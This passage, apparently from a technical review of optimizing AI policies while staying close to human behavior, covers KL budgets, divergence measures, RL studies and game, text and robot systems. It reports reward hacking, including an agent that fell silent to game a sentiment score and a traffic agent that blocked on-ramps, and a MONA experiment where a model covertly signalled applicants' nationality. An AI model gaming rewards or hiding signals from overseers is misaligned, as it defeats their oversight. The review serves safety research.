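Developers can't directly measure an assistant's distance from the translator, so they measure its distance from a learned copy of the translator. Cohen and colleagues argue that this weakens even a total KL budget. Training penalizes the copy heavily for giving too little probability to something the translator does, but only lightly for giving a little probability to something the translator never does. If the translator never forwards confidential files and the copy gives that action a 1% probability, the divergence is only about 0.01 nats in the direction that training measures. An assistant that matches the copy exactly then has zero divergence from it, even though the assistant's divergence from the translator is infinite.

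The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations, where a careful copy should be unsure. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized copy that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that the demonstrator will maximize the reward. Both have made identical predictions so far, so the record can't distinguish them, and the second has less weight only because its program is longer.

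If describing the event and the switch took an extra 20 bits, the second hypothesis would have about one-millionth of the first one's weight. An optimizer could commit to maximizing reward for a one-time penalty of about 14 nats, however long it continued afterwards. The number of bits depends on the event and the reward, and could be much larger. More recordings help surprisingly little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

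They tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model, which continued a written conversation between a teacher and a student. A trained agent wrote the teacher's lines and the original Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, which lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

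With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral (0.5). The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. The first few silences used much of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used very little. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior less reliably. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of cases.

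A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to make a 1-in-22,000 behavior certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from Mixtral. A threshold on each token would probably not have helped, because silence soon became one of Mixtral's more likely continuations.

The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can incur a one-time penalty to switch a human imitator to simple, unhuman behavior. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing plans are simple enough to incur only a small penalty, and the result was bad teaching, not a catastrophe.

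The proposed remedy is to measure distance from a more pessimistic copy, the imitator by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda that queries the demonstrator less and less often. It keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrator that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. It uses the leftover probability to ask for help. Suppose two hypotheses remain about what the translator would do with a client's file:

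| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Pessimistic copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the client | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Forward the file | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | 0.4 |

If the true hypothesis is among those the copy keeps, the copy never gives an action more probability than the translator does, so any KL limit relative to the copy is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the translator. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

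Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this copy for a large model. One obvious candidate is to train several models and take the lowest probability, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same hypothesis. The remedy excludes only what the demonstrators never do, so it gives much less protection against things people sometimes do, such as an employee padding invoices. It could also block good plans that include steps people would never take.

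### Meeting halfway

Paul Christiano proposed checking the AI's output with a second system that tries to tell it apart from a person's. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a game with a person, an AI and a classifier. The person always completes the task, but tries to do it in a way that the classifier mistakes for the AI's work. Training rewards the AI only when the classifier mistakes its work for the person's. It rewards neither the AI nor the classifier for good results, so all the planning toward the goal comes from the person.

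The classifier also works as a filter in use, because the system can reject any output that it thinks a person probably didn't produce. Suppose a perfect classifier sees equal numbers of outputs from each. It puts the probability that an output came from the AI at

π(a|s) / (π(a|s) + β(a|s))

Rejecting every output the classifier scores above 0.9 removes those the AI produces more than nine times as often as the person. This is similar to the quantilizer's limit on probability ratios. If the classifier is given a whole run of emails at once, it can also detect the path of twenty unusual choices that would each pass separately. A real classifier can miss outputs a person would be unlikely to produce, especially of a kind it wasn't trained on.

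Limiting the AI to actions a human might take makes it less capable. The trained AI can do only what the AI and the person can both do in the same way, which Christiano calls their "intersection". If the person can only walk and the AI can only crawl, the trained AI can't move at all.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a video-game example. The person sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do, so the classifier learns that whoever collects a star is human. Training then pushes the AI to chase stars, and it may score very few points even if it could have matched the person's score another way. Under Christiano's proposal, the person would notice this and stop collecting stars. The person could also use AI assistants, and together they might perform far above human level, but Christiano is unsure how often this would work.

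### Whether reinforcement learning leaves a language model's support

Language models offer a large-scale test of whether optimization stays within the support of its starting point. A base model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Reinforcement learning then often rewards it for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. This training goes well beyond one improvement step, since it takes many updates and usually many rounds of fresh attempts.

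Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such training mostly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already produce. They used *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

They compared base and trained models on math, programming and visual problems, using up to 1,024 attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k grew. In one training run, they followed the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems. The table shows its scores on held-out problems, in percent:

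| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Of 30 problems from the AIME 2024 competition, the base model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, they usually found at least one valid solution from the base model. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised scores at every k.

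They suggest that the base model guides the search too strongly. Most attempts that depart from its usual outputs produce nonsense and earn no reward, so training discourages them.

Several later papers dispute how much we can conclude from a falling pass@256. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem solved in one of eight attempts already has a pass@256 near 100%. Further training on it can't raise that score, but can still narrow the model's range of solutions. When they trained only on problems the model failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. With ordinary training, the model also learned to solve some problems it couldn't solve before, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

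Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added a few worked solutions from a teacher before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models', whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher supplied new methods, this is evidence for combining teacher solutions with reinforcement learning, and it is consistent with Yue and colleagues' result about learning from a stronger model.

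The statistician Chen Yang (2026) questioned the measurements in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. Base models write longer answers and run out of tokens more often, which can create or hide a crossover, the point where a trained model falls behind its base model as attempts increase. Among nine public models tested at ordinary token limits, only one crossover was statistically significant, and only narrowly. It was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. On 1,060 new problems with a generous token limit, two small models fell behind their base model after somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, but two larger ones showed no clear loss.

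The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems where training had made the model consistently give one wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and the other never.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as support. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note that a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, so "outside the support" has to mean too rare to find in a given number of attempts. With up to 16,384 attempts per problem, they found that one heavily trained model solved 48 problems its base model had missed, but missed 175 that the base model had solved. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, a similar model succeeded on its first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

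The most recent evidence favors a modified version of Yue and colleagues' claim. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting models on physics and math. Most of the gain came from finishing within the token limit or from answering more reliably. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang drew more samples or read the solutions. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the result may not apply to much larger models or longer training.

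Reweighting can still produce solutions that look new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the chance of completing a long solution falls exponentially with its length, and that improving the individual steps can let a model find solutions it previously could not. In a 20-step solution, raising the success rate of each step from 50% to 95% raises the chance of completing the whole solution from about one in a million to 36%. Every step was already well within the base model's support, but the model would almost never have found the full solution in 256 attempts.

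The same arithmetic applies to a harmful plan with 20 familiar steps. There is limited reassurance even if training only reweights what a base model already does, because a behavior that appears once in 256 attempts is within the base model's support, and training could make it routine. Pass@k counts correct answers, so these studies don't measure how often rare behaviors become routine.

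## Measuring how far the improved policy has moved

A developer who limits how far an assistant may move from the translator also needs to specify how to measure that distance. The common measures can rank two policies differently by how far they have moved, and a limit that looks strict on one measure can allow behavior that a limit on another measure would forbid.

### Five measures

*Total variation* is half the sum of the differences in probability:

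TV = ½ Σ |π(a|s) − β(a|s)|

Total variation (TV) is the share of probability that has moved between actions. It also limits how well a judge can tell the two policies apart. If a single reply is equally likely to come from the assistant or the translator, the judge can name its source correctly at most (1 + TV)/2 of the time. TV limits how much the probability of any event can change, but only in absolute terms. With a TV of 0.01, a one-in-a-million action can become a one-in-a-hundred action.

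KL divergence depends on the order in which the two policies are compared. The penalty behind exponential weighting uses KL(π‖β), which averages log[π(a|s)/β(a|s)] over the assistant's actions. Any finite limit on it rules out actions the translator never takes. The reverse, KL(β‖π), averages log[β(a|s)/π(a|s)] over the translator's actions. It is infinite if the assistant completely stops doing something the translator does, but it increases only slightly when the assistant adds new behavior.

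*Chi-squared divergence* averages the probability ratio itself over the assistant's actions, and subtracts 1 so that identical policies score zero:

χ² = Σ π(a|s)²/β(a|s) − 1

Without the logarithm, large ratios count for much more. The *largest probability ratio*, M, involves no averaging. It is the only one of these measures that limits each action's probability to a fixed multiple of its human probability, which is why the quantilizer's harm bound depends on it.

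The table shows these measures for the client's delivery question, where the human probabilities are 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 and the scores are 0, 1 and 10.

| Rule | TV | KL(π‖β) | KL(β‖π) | χ² | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, h = 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 2.6 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.67 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 9.6 |
| Exponential, h = 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 30 | 56 |
| Greedy | 0.99 | 4.6 | infinite | 99 | 100 |

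The greedy policy always promises overnight delivery, so its KL(π‖β) is log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. For exponential weighting, KL(π‖β) equals h times the new average score minus log Σ β(a|s) exp(hQ(s, a)). At h = 0.5, that is 0.5 × 5.75 − 0.98, or 1.9 nats.

Best-of-10 has moved further than exponential weighting at h = 0.5 according to total variation and KL(β‖π), because it almost stops sending the usual timetable. Exponential weighting has moved further according to the other three measures, because it makes the overnight promise 56 times as likely. A developer who worries about rare disasters should pay more attention to those three.

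They also have a fixed order of strictness:

KL(π‖β) ≤ log(1 + χ²) ≤ log M

Limiting M also limits the KL and chi-squared divergences, because an average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average, and an average ratio can't exceed the largest one. But a small KL divergence doesn't imply a small chi-squared divergence, as *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) points out. That paper argues for chi-squared because it measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. If ε² is the average squared error on the translator's actions, the average error on the assistant's actions is at most √((1 + χ²)ε²). When ε is 0.1, this bound is 0.19 for best-of-10 and 0.56 for exponential weighting at h = 0.5.

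The three quantities in the inequality are Rényi divergences of orders 1, 2 and infinity. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) compares KL with higher orders when the training reward is heavy-tailed. Under a KL penalty, the better "gold" reward first rose with the training reward and then fell. With higher orders, the two rewards moved together more consistently.

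### One distance, very different risks

Best-of-N shows how much the choice of measure matters. Averaging the logarithm of its probability ratio, Nuᴺ⁻¹ at rank u, over the selected actions gives

log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 10, the formula log N − (N − 1)/N gives 1.4 nats. Researchers long used this formula as the exact KL divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. For example, with two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so unlikely that the N draws rarely include the same one twice. With the three delivery replies, repeats are common and the true value is 1.1 nats.

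Suppose the translator takes some disastrous action once in a million decisions. Best-of-10 can raise the probability of that action to at most one in a hundred thousand. The table shows, for each of the five measures, how likely the disaster could be if a developer knew only that a policy had moved no further by that measure than best-of-10 can.

| What the developer limits | Limit | Highest probability of the disaster |
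|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 10 | 0.001% |
| χ² | 4.3 | 0.2% |
| KL(π‖β) | 1.4 nats | 13% |
| Total variation | 0.70 | 70% |
| KL(β‖π) | 6.7 nats | 99.9% |

Readers therefore can't infer much about rare actions from a KL of 1.4 unless they also know which rule produced the policy. Even a KL(π‖β) of 0.01 nats, the value for the mildest rule in the delivery example, allows a one-in-a-million action to become about 1,600 times as likely.

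KL is more informative about common events. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation, the largest change in any event's probability, is at most √(KL/2). A KL of 0.01 nats therefore allows a change of at most about 7 percentage points. At 2 nats the bound reaches 100 percentage points, so it no longer rules anything out. *TMS* (2026) uses a looser version, which reaches 100 percentage points at 0.5 nats, to bound the change in a model's average score on any test scored from 0 to 1.

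### Adding up over a run

The probability of a whole run of emails is the product of the assistant's choices and the clients' responses. A client who receives a given email responds in the same way whoever wrote it, so the clients' part cancels in the ratio between the two policies. The logarithm then turns the remaining product into a sum:

KL(whole run) = E[Σ KL(π(·|sₜ)‖β(·|sₜ))]

The average is over the situations the *assistant* reaches, including ones the translator never faced.

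Across replies, KL divergences add while the largest ratios multiply. Over 100 delivery questions at h = 0.1, the total KL divergence is 1 nat, but the largest possible ratio for the whole run is 2.6¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴¹. That ratio describes the worst run, in which every reply promises overnight delivery. Such a run remains extremely unlikely, so the KL divergence describes a typical run much better.

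KL adds up across decisions, so the limit from Pinsker's inequality grows with the square root of the number of decisions. At 0.01 nats per decision, the limit is 71 percentage points after 100 decisions. After about 200, it reaches 100 points and no longer rules anything out. Language-model papers often report KL per token, which makes the total easy to overlook. At 0.3 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a total KL of 150 nats.

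### Small changes in actions, large changes in situations

Small differences per decision can add up to a large change that a per-decision average doesn't show. Suppose a client stays until a brusque reply makes them leave permanently. The translator sends such a reply 1% of the time and the assistant 2% of the time, so the KL divergence is 0.004 nats per reply. With γ at 0.99, the share of discounted time after the client has left rises from 50% to 66%.

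The *occupancy measure* captures this directly. It gives the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each situation taking each action:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)]

The bracket after γᵗ equals 1 when the policy is in situation s and takes action a at time t, and 0 otherwise. A policy's return is its average reward under the occupancy measure, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with nearly the same occupancy measure therefore have nearly the same average reward for any bounded reward function, including one nobody has written down.

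*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a task much like the client example to prove that penalizing the average divergence between action probabilities can't guarantee a real improvement. For any choice of divergence and penalty weight, there is a task where a policy improves the penalized score but does worse than the starting policy on the true reward. Adding up the divergence over the run would help. In the client example, the discounted total is 0.13 nats, which by Pinsker's inequality limits the shift to at most 26 percentage points, compared with an actual shift of 17.

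They then tested the alternatives in simulators where the measured reward leaves something out. In the traffic task, the program controls a few cars among simulated human drivers and earns reward for average speed. Without a limit, it learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. In the glucose task, the program gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the measured reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The pandemic reward omits the political downsides of lockdowns, and the robot in the tomato grid can earn reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

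The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each measure. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL between actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
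| χ² between actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL between occupancy measures | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² between occupancy measures | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The problem is clearest in the glucose results, where a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the starting policy's actions but let patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. Limiting the change in action probabilities prevented this drift but also eliminated the improvement. Limiting the change in the occupancy measure achieved 86% of the gain available from training on the true reward, but only 11% in the pandemic task, so using the right measure doesn't ensure a large gain.

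Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty strength for these results using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. They also tested a version that compares only the situations reached, not the actions taken. With chi-squared, this version did better than the full one in the pandemic task (−10.68) but barely improved on the starting policy in the traffic task (−2.18).

The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because the whole answer is one action and nothing follows it. There, chi-squared gave a reward of 16.94 and KL gave 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. The distinction should matter more for an assistant that exchanges many emails with people who react to them.

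### Checking against what the person did

Developers rarely know the translator's probabilities, but they have a record of which reply the translator sent each time. Testing how often the assistant picks the same reply, a common yardstick for programs that imitate chess players, can give a higher score to an assistant that has moved further from the translator's behavior. An assistant that always sends the usual timetable would match 70% of the delivery replies, even though it has dropped two of the translator's three replies. One that copies the translator's probabilities exactly would match only 57%, because both choose partly at random.

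A better test is the behavior cloning loss, the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded choices. This loss equals KL(β‖π) plus a constant that reflects how unpredictable the translator is, so a developer can compare two versions of an assistant without knowing β. But neither test is sensitive to rare new behavior. If a perfect copy began behaving very differently in 1% of cases, its match rate would fall by about 0.6 percentage points, less than the sampling error from 1,000 decisions.

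To find such behavior, the developer has to check whether the translator might have done what the assistant does. Christiano's classifier, which tries to tell an AI's work from a person's, automates this check. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the new policy's situations and actions from the old one's, and used its output to estimate the occupancy divergence. The quality of the classifier limits the accuracy of that estimate.

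### Distance and forgetting

A model that has moved little from its starting point should also keep the abilities and habits that nobody retests. Researchers call the loss of old abilities during new training *catastrophic forgetting*. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reported that KL(π₀‖π), measured on the *new* task, predicts this forgetting, where π₀ is the starting model.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on math, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with no KL penalty left the old scores nearly unchanged, while training on example answers often lowered them for the same gain in the new skill. To study the cause, the researchers took a small network that had learned to recognize digits and clothing, trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about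 clothing. KL(π₀‖π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for the other direction of KL, 80% for total variation and 34% to 58% for measures of how far the network's weights had moved. For the language models, KL(π₀‖π) explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation for the difference between the methods connects to filtered imitation. If answers are simply right or wrong, the always-right policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀) is the starting policy with its wrong answers removed. Its divergence is log(1/p), where p is the starting policy's share of right answers. Reinforcement learning samples from the model itself and tends toward this nearby solution, whereas training on example answers from elsewhere can move the model much further. When they trained the small network on labels designed to keep the KL divergence as low as possible, it forgot even less than with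 reinforcement learning.

Other papers have found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52, so KL explained about 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six models per comparison. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that KL tracked forgetting for a method that makes random changes to the weights, but not for a standard form of reinforcement learning.

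Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets!*, offer a reason for the inconsistency. When they trained vision-language models on a series of recent tasks, reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting. A KL penalty measured on the current task did not prevent this and slowed learning on the new task. They prove that the KL divergence on an old task's prompts limits the loss on that task. Divergence on the new task is a good substitute only if the two sets of prompts are similar.

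This seems the most plausible reading of the mixed results. A distance covers only the situations where someone measured it, and behavior can change a lot with the situation. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Qwen3 models with "thinking" mode off and on, without changing the weights. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of unsafe final answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. An email assistant might likewise stay close to the translator on routine requests but behave quite differently when a client threatens to sue.

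### Does distance track danger?

Farquhar and colleagues raise a more basic objection in the appendix to MONA. They argue that the distance that a KL penalty measures has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is, how hard the policy is to supervise, or how surprising it is. They add that the right penalty strength is hard to judge, especially if the overseer can't detect reward hacking.

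If the translator signs one email in ten with "Best wishes" and the assistant signs every email that way, the KL divergence is 2.3 nats. If the translator would approve a fraudulent invoice once in a million cases and the assistant would do so once in a thousand, the divergence is 0.006 nats. Measured by KL, the harmless change in sign-offs is almost 400 times as large as the change in fraud approvals.

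A limit on distance from human behavior can reduce danger without distinguishing dangerous actions from safe ones, as long as people rarely do dangerous things. This works when the limit is on the largest probability ratio, but the invoice example shows that a limit on KL gives little protection.

Laidlaw and colleagues provide a stronger reply by connecting distance to the true reward. Let r be the correlation between the measured and true rewards across the situations and actions of the starting policy. If the new policy stays within the starting policy's support, then

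true gain ≥ (1/r) × [measured gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Each gain is expressed in standard deviations of its own reward under the starting policy, and χ² compares occupancy measures. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25, the subtracted term is 0.3. The largest possible measured gain at that distance is 0.5, which would guarantee a true gain of at least 0.25. The theorem also gives the penalty strength as a formula in r, which addresses the complaint about tuning. The overseer only has to judge the kinds of things people already do, which is much easier than judging an AI's new strategies.

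The correlation r is hard to estimate. Suppose a disaster lowers the true reward by a million and happens once in a million human decisions. It would lower r considerably, but a record of 10,000 decisions would almost certainly not contain it. The developer would then overestimate r and set the penalty too low. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that in some tasks the guarantee never rises above zero, even though a better policy exists.

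In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained five language models to be safe, then trained them further on grade-school math with many different settings. Safety and helpfulness both fell as the KL divergence per token grew, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at about 0.3 nats in every model. But larger models lost less at the same divergence, so a safe limit for one model may be too loose for another.

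None of these replies deals with the difficulty of supervision. In MONA's loan experiment, the model covertly signaled an applicant's nationality in an ordinary-looking summary. Suppose people use two phrases equally often, and an AI uses one for citizens and the other for foreigners. The chosen phrase becomes only twice as likely, a shift of 0.69 nats. A limit loose enough to allow useful improvement would usually allow this signal too, and someone reading a single summary would see nothing unusual.

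## Systems trained to improve on human data in games, text and robotics

Most of the demonstrators in the experiments so far were simulated controllers, but several teams have built complete systems from recordings of real people. Their results are easy to misread because a system can do far better than its copy of people and still do worse than the people themselves.

### Games

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) took networks that imitate human players and added search before each move. For chess they used Maia, a set of networks that other researchers had trained to imitate Lichess players, with about 10 million games for each of three skill ratings. For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. Each network estimates how likely a person is to play each move and how the game will turn out. The outcome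 estimate is also learned from human games, so it approximates V^β.

The search explores 50 short lines of play from the current position. Along each line, it repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · β(a|s) · √(total visits) / (visits to a + 1)

The first term favors moves that have led to good positions so far. The second favors moves that people often play and that the search has rarely tried. The program then chooses a move with probability proportional to the number of times the search visited it. This approximately solves a trade-off between value and KL divergence from the copy, as Jacob and colleagues explain. A large c leaves the copy almost unchanged, and a c near zero makes the choice almost greedy, so c works like the inverse of step strength.

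The table shows how often the program's favorite move was the one a person had played, in percent.

| Players copied and predicted | Copy alone | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rating 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rating 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rating 1900 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

A moderate amount of search made the programs much stronger and more like human players. At some settings, they predicted human moves better than the imitation model without search and won more than 90% of games against it. After an adjustment to the search's probabilities, the behavior cloning loss improved too, so the gain in prediction doesn't depend on counting only the move rated most likely.

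A policy trained to imitate people can become both stronger and more human if it started out weaker than they are. Except in the fastest games, the strongest Maia network plays hundreds of rating points below the players it imitates. Good players plan ahead, and a network that picks a move without searching can't fully reproduce the results. Adding search restored some of what was lost in imitation, which would explain why it helped most with the strongest players.

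A copy can also err by playing better than the people it imitates. The weakest Maia network seems to do this when it sticks to their most common moves, because their individual mistakes average out. Some improvement over people can therefore occur without an evaluator. Jacob and colleagues didn't test their programs against people, so the win rates measure only improvement over the copy.

These programs take one improvement step, because their networks are not retrained after the search, but they look several moves ahead. The same paper's method for Diplomacy, piKL, looks only one turn ahead. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players secretly choose orders for their armies and carry them out at the same time. The "no-press" version allows no messages between players.

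The program samples up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from a model β that imitates human play. A network trained on human games scores the positions that would follow. The program then searches for a policy π for each player that maximizes the player's expected score against the others, minus a penalty of λ · KL(π‖β). This is the trade-off behind exponential weighting, with h = 1/λ.

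With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as accurately as the copy did and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. Two earlier programs trained by self-play predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders.

The penalty for departing from human play can help a program win because the result also depends on what the other players do. A program that models everyone as playing a mathematically ideal strategy will poorly predict opponents who play like people. An email assistant also deals with people who react to it, so staying close to human behavior may help it for the same reason.

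Jacob and colleagues also prove that, after enough rounds of calculation, the program's KL divergence from the copy is at most the largest possible reward divided by λ. If the largest reward is 1, this bound is 10 nats at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001. The theorem therefore guarantees very little at the settings they used, and the prediction tests are much better evidence that the program stayed human-like.

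Later Diplomacy programs combined this kind of search with more training. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, a program trained by self-play with a penalty for departing from a model that imitates human play. Two versions played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both had higher average scores than all other participants who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating.

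*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, which combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning to play the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Unlike the piKL experiments, these tournaments compare the programs directly with people. But both programs used reinforcement learning beyond a single step, so their scores don't show how much one step contributed.

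### Text

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), an early example in text, was a version of the language model GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. OpenAI first trained it to imitate about 6,000 recordings of people doing the same task, then trained a reward model on about 21,500 human comparisons between answers. The best version made 64 complete attempts at each question and returned the answer the reward model scored highest.

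People preferred these answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time, and to single answers from the cloned model 68% of the time. The last comparison measures the effect of one improvement step, because the same model produced both sets of answers and only the selection differed. When OpenAI instead trained the clone by reinforcement learning against the reward model, people preferred the trained model's answers to the original clone's 58% of the time.

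A 56% preference is a small advantage over the demonstrators, and part of it may come from averaging out their mistakes, as with the weakest Maia network. Selection kept the system fairly close to its copy of the demonstrators, since it could make no attempt more than 64 times as likely and the KL divergence was at most 3.2 nats. The preferences are weaker evidence about accuracy, because the reward model learned from similar human judgements, and people may have missed the same errors both when producing that training data and when evaluating the answers.

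Developers of leading language models now go well beyond a single step with the kind of outcome-based reinforcement learning that Shan Yang examined in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026). Robotics has closer current examples of modest improvement on human data.

### Robots

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by the company Physical Intelligence. Its training method, RECAP, begins with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots.

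The evaluator predicts how much longer a task will take, with a large penalty for failure. At first it learns only from the demonstrations, so it estimates V^β. RECAP then applies the guidance method of Frans and colleagues, labeling each recorded action as good or bad based on its advantage. The guidance strength is usually 1, so the method amounts to filtered imitation.

RECAP labels about 30% of the demonstrated actions as good. If that share were the same in every situation, no action could become more than 3.3 times as likely as under the demonstrators. But RECAP sets one threshold for each task, so the ratio can be larger in situations where a smaller share of actions passes. The labels are also noisy because at this stage RECAP, like AWR, calculates an action's advantage from how the rest of that one demonstration went.

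Next, the model imitates extra demonstrations of the task it will perform. The robot then attempts the task, and for most tasks a person sometimes takes over to correct it. Amin and colleagues retrain the evaluator and the policy on all the data, including the earlier demonstrations, and automatically label every human correction as good.

This practice more than doubled successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final model succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on every task except varied laundry, and the company ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight. On T-shirts and shorts, where the robot practiced without corrections, two rounds raised output by 50%. Amin and colleagues don't measure how far the robot moved from human behavior, but they mention that it came close to the expert operator's speed, which made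 it hard for people to step in with corrections.

In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led to failure. It succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so corrections may have contributed.

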